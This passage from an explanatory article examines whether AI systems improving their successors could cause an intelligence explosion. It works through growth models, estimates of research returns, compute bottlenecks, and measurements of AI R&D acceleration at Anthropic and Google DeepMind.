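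Dividing a project among many copies does not speed it up without limit either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the fraction of the work that n workers can share. If they can share 90% of a project, 10,000 copies finish it just under ten times as fast as one copy would. The company may do better to give them thousands of separate projects, but those projects then need chips for experiments. If it has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 to run the copies, each copy has nine left for its experiments. A team of 1,000 people would have 100 each.

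### Limits that machines have and people do not

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a chip and its cooling take 1,500 watts, a copy of an AI system that occupies one chip uses as much power as 75 brains, and 10,000 copies use 15 megawatts. But the copy produces words about 19 times as fast as a person speaks, and it runs 4.2 times as many hours a week as a person works, while the person's brain also uses energy outside working hours. On these assumptions, the two use roughly the same energy per word.

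A three-month training run on 100,000 such chips would use about as much energy as 60,000 brains do in their first 30 years. The company can spread that energy over all the copies it runs, but before it has any copies, it must supply 150 megawatts at one site or across several linked sites.

Machines also need far more examples than people do. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280. At 100,000 words each, that is about 730 million words. A model trained on ten trillion words would have read nearly 14,000 times as much. It would know something about almost every subject, which no person does, but needing so many examples is a particular problem where they are scarce, as with full-scale training runs.

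The speed of a single copy depends heavily on memory. To write a token, the chip usually has to read the model's weights from its memory. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, so if the memory delivers 3,200 gigabytes per second, the chip can read the weights at most 50 times a second, however fast it calculates. It can use each reading to write one token for each of many copies, which produces more text in total but does not make any copy faster. Developers can make each copy faster by serving fewer users at a time or dividing the model among chips. Opus 5's fast mode runs about 2.5 times as fast as its standard mode. But chips that share a model have to exchange data, and Genewein and colleagues warn that these exchanges and memory limits could reduce the gains from larger systems.

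A company that wants more chips must also wait for manufacturers to make them, and an improvement to the training recipe reaches the copies only after a new training run, which can take months for a leading model. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with replies, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who argues that intelligence depends on experience and training and so cannot grow explosively. The reply is that a machine could gather experience through a billion copies at once and share it among them. This would help more with learning that the copies can divide up than with training in which each round depends on the result of the previous one.

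### Whether people already improve themselves

Another objection is that people have been improving their own abilities for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who sees no reason to single out AI when "we already have billions of humans". *SRG 4*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists writing, printing and digital text editing among the changes that made human organizations smarter. Sotala reports Bach's argument, similar to Naam's, that AI will make companies, churches and universities more powerful without changing what they are.

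Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They regard human culture as a form of recursive improvement, because people use the knowledge and tools of earlier generations to produce better ones. They say the same of the division of labor, which frees people to specialize. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food, even with every book he needed. They think culture and cooperation have done much more than genetic change to raise human abilities in recent history.

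Yudkowsky calls this process only "weakly" self-improving, because the brains that do the improving stay much the same. In a "strongly" self-improving process, each improvement would also make the improver more intelligent. Sotala similarly says that people have engaged in recursive self-improvement "to a limited extent".

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the improver is a brain, whose basic design culture has changed very little, or a laboratory with its staff, library and computers, which has improved enormously since 1700. AI systems can improve in both ways. An agent that writes a useful tool or leaves notes for later copies adds to something like a culture, while a company that trains a new model with a better recipe changes the equivalent of the brain.

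The effort of passing on knowledge may matter more than the definition. Every child has to learn to read, and as a field grows, its students have more to learn before they can add to it. Developers often train a new model from scratch too, but they do this once for all its copies. Each human generation has therefore had to spend a growing share of its effort on education, while a company that runs more copies of a model needs less training per copy.

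This is a good reason to expect machines to accumulate knowledge faster than people have, but it does not show how much faster. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring a growth rate from human history. Culture grew exponentially because human brains were already powerful when it began. A self-improving AI would start weak, so its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

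### Which advantages speed up AI research

Faster thinking speeds up research much less when experiments take a long time to run. Suppose a researcher spends three hours planning an experiment, and a machine plans it 20 times as fast, in nine minutes. If the experiment takes ten minutes to run, the whole cycle falls from 190 minutes to 19. If it takes 45 hours, as one of Lin and colleagues' small training runs would on a single chip, the cycle falls from 48 hours to just over 45. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about artificial researchers in general, which would still have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

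Copying an AI system helps most with work that needs many workers but few chips, such as writing code, searching for bugs, reading papers and checking results. It also lets a company run many small experiments at once. It helps less with full-scale training runs, because even if a hundred copies propose ideas for the next run, they still have to choose one.

Some long training runs, such as OPT-175B's, need constant attention. A single AI agent could monitor such a run without rest, if it could recognize the warning signs. A large working memory should also help, since a fault may come from a setting that someone changed weeks earlier.

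Fast signals over long distances matter mainly to companies that want to train one model at several sites, and even for them bandwidth matters more. A long lifespan hardly matters, since companies usually replace their leading models within months.

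## How fast repeated improvement could go

Each successor can take less time to develop than the last only if AI systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month on a fixed set of chips. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the system's efficiency. The same chips can then run two copies, which together write two papers a month.

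Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two copies write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress continues but keeps slowing. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months.

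### The growth equation

Economists describe this kind of feedback with a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems doing the research, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The returns parameter r determines how much the rate rises as A rises. Doubling A doubles the rate if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so capability initially rises at the same rate in every row.

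| r | A after 1 year | A after 1.5 years | A after 1.9 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | linear |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite after 2 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and when r is 1.5, it takes 29% less time. For any r above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that A passes every finite level by a certain date. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a singularity.

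Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use the equation expect it to stop matching reality before the singularity. It could still be a good description for a few months, and capability could rise enormously in that time.

The value of r also depends on how one measures capability. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points every year, r is 0 for its rating but 1 for its strength. Ord shows that a singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

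### Where r comes from

Many recent estimates of r start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two parameters describe familiar problems of research:

- λ (at most 1) accounts for duplicated effort. When twice as many people work at the same time, they achieve less than twice as much, because some of them do the same work and all of them have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers multiplies their output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.
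- β (above 0) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of their previous percentage rate.

If the number of researchers stays constant, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributes the exponential growth of the past to better technology allowing the population to grow, which increased the number of researchers.

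AI systems could close this loop much more directly. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and assume that AI systems do all the research. The number of AI researchers is then the available compute C multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies output by 1.62, while the added difficulty multiplies it by 0.71, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15%. If β were 0.9, r would be 0.8, and the growth rate would fall by 13% with each doubling.

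This model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What the estimates show

Researchers can estimate these parameters from past human research. They usually report the ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Some authors also call this ratio r, which is confusing. The ratio differs from the exponent in the growth equation, although both pass 1 when λ passes β. For example, when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

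Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The last column shows the exponent r calculated from each estimate, assuming researchers never duplicate effort (λ = 1). A lower λ would bring every value of r closer to 1.

| Software | λ/β | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 | 1.09 |
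| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 1.29 (0.75 to 1.58) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, which is closer to today's leading AI than the others. The central estimate is above the threshold, but the range covering the middle 90% of the probability extends well below it. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's preliminary finding that the ratio for language models is at least as high.

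All these estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, although the average quality of researchers may have changed. The computer vision estimate measures training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. The most important weakness is that the calculation attributes all progress to researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if experiments also drive progress, and better software does not make them much cheaper, this simple model overstates the case for a singularity. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the estimates suggestive but consider the data weak and the model a poor fit for AI research.

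Growth could be very fast even if the ratio is below 1. Forethought imagines that AI systems have taken over all the research and that software efficiency first doubles in a month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency would still rise 32-fold in 300 days. With a ratio of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency would become infinite after about 81 days, which is less time than a single training run for a leading model can take.

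### Why improvement comes in rounds

Ord's main objection to these models is that the growth equation assumes every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. After an AI system finds an improvement, somebody has to build it into a successor before it can speed up the search. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

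The generation time is the time one full round of improvement takes. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round raises capability by a finite amount, so capability on that date is also finite, however large the gains are. For example, a system that starts with a capability of 2 and squares it every year has a huge but finite capability of about 10³⁰⁸ after ten years.

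Ord proves that a singularity requires two things. Capability must grow without limit over the rounds, and the rounds must shorten so fast that their total time is finite. It isn't enough for their length to approach zero. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4 years. The total grows without limit, so there is never a singularity. If the total is finite, even a fixed gain in each round produces one.

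In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example that meets both conditions. AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of computers, then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast. As with Chalmers's ever faster machines, the rounds take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because of the time needed to make and install new chips. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later round.

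| Time since the start | Computer speed with no minimum | Computer speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 times |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 times |

A minimum round length replaces the singularity with exponential growth, but computer speed still increases 4,096-fold a year. For the first 46.5 months, nobody could distinguish this case from the one with no minimum by measuring computer speed. Predicting what would happen next would require knowing how short a round could become.

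Rising growth rates are therefore poor evidence that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the simplest equation would suggest a singularity. But Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without one. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

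### What sets the minimum

Some rounds of improvement are much shorter than others. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, while designing a better pretraining process takes months and rewriting a harness takes seconds. But a model that keeps rewriting its harness will probably soon run out of useful changes unless something else about the model improves too. So a company could have some very short rounds and still depend on the slow ones.

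Training time is one of the main obstacles that Forethought considers, but it replies that more efficient software can also shorten training runs, so the minimum training time might keep falling. This is plausible up to a point, because a company could use a more efficient training method to produce an equally good model in less time. However, Forethought also observes that developers usually prefer to use efficiency gains to train a more capable model.

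Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He defines a number R that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If research is very fast, the rate at which they grow approaches

ln(R) / τ

where τ is the length of a cycle. This means that an improvement's effects can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, they can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Doing more research within each cycle cannot raise this limit, but cutting the cycle to three months would raise it to about fivefold.

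People could also deliberately impose a minimum time between rounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. If each round doubled capability, as in Solomonoff's example, capability could grow up to 64-fold or 16-fold a year. The real figures would be lower, since building the next model would take time too.

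Such a rule would limit the number of rounds but not the gain in each one, so a company might make bigger changes in each round. The rule would also have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

### When experiments set the pace

A round of AI research includes experiments as well as thinking, and faster thinking does not shorten the experiments. Amdahl's law therefore limits the benefit of faster thinking, just as it limits the benefit of dividing a project among many copies. Suppose a round takes 24 months, 18 for thinking and six for experiments. Thinking ten times as fast makes the round 3.1 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 3.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than four times as fast, because the experiments would still take six months.

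This greatly changes Solomonoff's example. If thinking time halves after each round but the experiments always take six months, the first four rounds take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and later rounds get closer to six months. After four years, computer speed has doubled only twice, so computers are four times as fast instead of infinitely fast. In the long run, their speed quadruples each year.

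AI systems could loosen this limit by needing fewer or smaller experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model in their tests already needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same result. More efficient software also lets a company train the same small model on fewer chips. But if the company also trains larger models, its experiments may have to grow too for the results to apply to those models.

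Economists describe this as a question of how easily one input can replace another, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, labor and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula combines compute K and labor L into a single amount of research effort F:

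F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of compute. Suppose that the two have equal weight and a company gets 1,000 times as much labor but no more compute.

| σ | Research effort after a 1,000-fold rise in labor |
|---|---|
| 0 | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a round that is half thinking and half experiments. So the effect of adding a vast number of AI researchers depends heavily on σ.

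### Whether labor can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If a company responds by using far more compute per employee, this suggests that it can easily replace one with the other. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

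A second model assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Each calculation became cheaper, but AI models grew so much that the cost of one of these experiments rose faster than salaries. The second model gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

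The two answers have opposite implications for a singularity. Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for each case, which one can express as a value of r:

- If σ is above 1, r is 1 + λ − β, as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r is 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β.
- If σ is below 1, r eventually falls to 1 − β, because compute limits the research effort however much labor there is.

With λ at 0.7 and β and γ at 0.5, these formulas give 1.2, 0.85 and 0.5. In the last case, r could exceed 1 only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

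Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. One of the two inputs to the second model is the number of large experiments a company could run, and under this assumption that number never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

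The first estimate has a problem too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of compute, and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

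### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ directly. Instead they multiply three quantities to get the overall strength of the feedback:

1. the return to research, λ/β
2. the increase in research effort from a given gain in model capability
3. the gain in model capability from a given increase in software efficiency

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or training compute. Most of the bottlenecks already discussed would lower the second quantity. If experiments limited the pace of research, for example, a more capable model would add little to research effort.

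The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score of AI capability. One estimate from past models is that doubling software efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which suggests a return to research of 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency. On these estimates, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

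Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic employees have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. The strength of the feedback would then be about 0.56. At that strength, a 1% increase in research effort raises software efficiency by 1%, which increases research effort by another 0.56%, then by 0.32%, and so on. Efficiency rises by about 2.3% in total, so the feedback more than doubles the effect of the original increase but cannot by itself keep progress accelerating.

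This conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly improvement in software efficiency that range from threefold to tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls from the 9% per point they calculate to about 7%. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, well below either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since companies now use far more compute to run AI researchers. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

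The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and the contribution of each point seems to be rising. Two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation treats AI development as a single process, but companies also learn from one another. Burtsev shows that AI progress as a whole can amplify itself even if no single company's progress does. For example, if two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's, neither would reach 1 alone, but their combined R would be 1.1. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore wrongly rule out acceleration, even shortly before it began.

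### How an acceleration could end

AI systems are likely to speed up some parts of AI development more than others, which could produce a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose two processes each use half the compute for training a model, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could make training more than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip, so its performance can at most double.

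Some improvements may also need more training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, progress in software could slow when compute stops growing, even if AI systems keep finding new ideas. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, AI systems could look for methods that work well with the chips they have.

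Compute is unlikely to stop growing altogether, because more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips. This feedback through the economy could ease the shortage of compute for experiments, but it is slower than feedback through software and easier to block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

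Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace human researchers set. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

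The ceiling could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than a different kind of system running on the same chips, and that the available training data may leave out skills a system cannot learn in any other way. Nobody has a reliable estimate of where the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) takes its limits on efficiency from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, as one of the two explained in an online discussion. The same author accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater than the range in their simulations, which makes very large explosions more likely than in the simulations.

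AI progress could also be dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that if AI systems made research ten times as fast, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace, even if the speedup never increased.

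## What the AI companies have measured so far

AI companies have begun to measure how much their own systems speed up the development of new ones. The results range from an eightfold gain to none, largely because they are based on different measures: the amount of code engineers produce, employees' estimates of their own output, and how quickly new models improve.

### Code per engineer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also counted how many lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second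 quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The rise closely followed Claude's new abilities, so Claude probably caused most of it. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If a model writes 200 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50, the count goes up, but the company has 150 more lines to maintain.

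Anthropic also has some evidence about the quality of Claude's work. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. However, another instance of Claude judged whether it had succeeded, and the mix of tasks people gave Claude changed over time.

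Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the estimate doesn't mean that it gained four years of progress.

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures and that the company published them days after it filed to go public. Anthropic had a commercial reason to present its models as very productive.

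### Employees' estimates of their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out low-priority extras such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower but thought a several-fold gain was plausible.

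Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the most demanding interpretation of the figure, that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. An employee could honestly report a fourfold gain by considering only the tasks that Claude helps with. If someone used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week on programming and now does the same programming in four, the week's work takes 28 hours, an overall gain of about 1.4-fold.

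METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cited that survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

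Surveying 130 people addresses the complaint about sample size, but not METR's other complaint, that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. If most employees overestimate the gain, surveying more of them makes the estimate more precise but still too high.

In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result is now out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were presumably the people AI helped most, so their absence made the measured benefit too small.

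The second experiment had other weaknesses. METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which also affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. The 2025 trial therefore still gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, but it is a poor guide to how fast they work with current tools.

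### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve, instead of how fast people work, can avoid many of these problems. Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August 2026, that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further gains.

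The private version of the report was less certain still. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

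METR also did a much larger study inside the company, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

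The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR analyzed the data in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
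| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

All of these analyses show some acceleration, though the lowest estimate shows almost none. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

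The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The estimate is based on test scores for well-specified tasks, so it does not show that the real-world usefulness of Anthropic's models is growing twice as fast. METR also warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If many questions are too easy for the newest models, the index depends on the few that remain hard, which makes its estimate of recent progress less reliable.

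### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI labor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup at Anthropic, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that reinforcement learning had let the same amount of research produce more progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

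Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine the two numbers. If progress is 1.9 times its earlier rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI would have sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. This was much more than they had expected. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had implied a probability below 4% of a speedup of that size by November 2026.

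Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public and used it extensively. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

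Anthropic also dropped a plan for METR to verify how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion.

These restrictions affect the explanation of the speedup more than its measurement. METR published its estimates from the index with a range of alternatives, so readers can see how much the estimates depend on the method. But readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's assertion that AI caused most of the speedup, though METR has no obvious motive to flatter Anthropic and had criticized Anthropic's reports before.

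The exact size matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. The estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show whether the threshold has been met. METR also mentions that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

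### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety and security report for the model of that name, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no comparable speedup in its own work. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organizational investment.

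About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. This figure and Anthropic's 80% could both be true of the same company, because Anthropic measured who wrote the code and Google DeepMind measured how often a person was involved. A change in which an engineer typed one sentence of instructions and an AI system wrote 500 lines would count as AI's work by Anthropic's measure and as needing a person by Google DeepMind's.

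The difference between the two capability trends is harder to explain away. Anthropic's models may be more useful for AI research, or its staff may use them more. The companies also use different indexes, and a trend can look steady until results from several more models show that it has changed. Including the newest unreleased models made the acceleration at Anthropic much easier to see.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more enthusiastic account a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems, and attributes a faster release schedule to this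 help.

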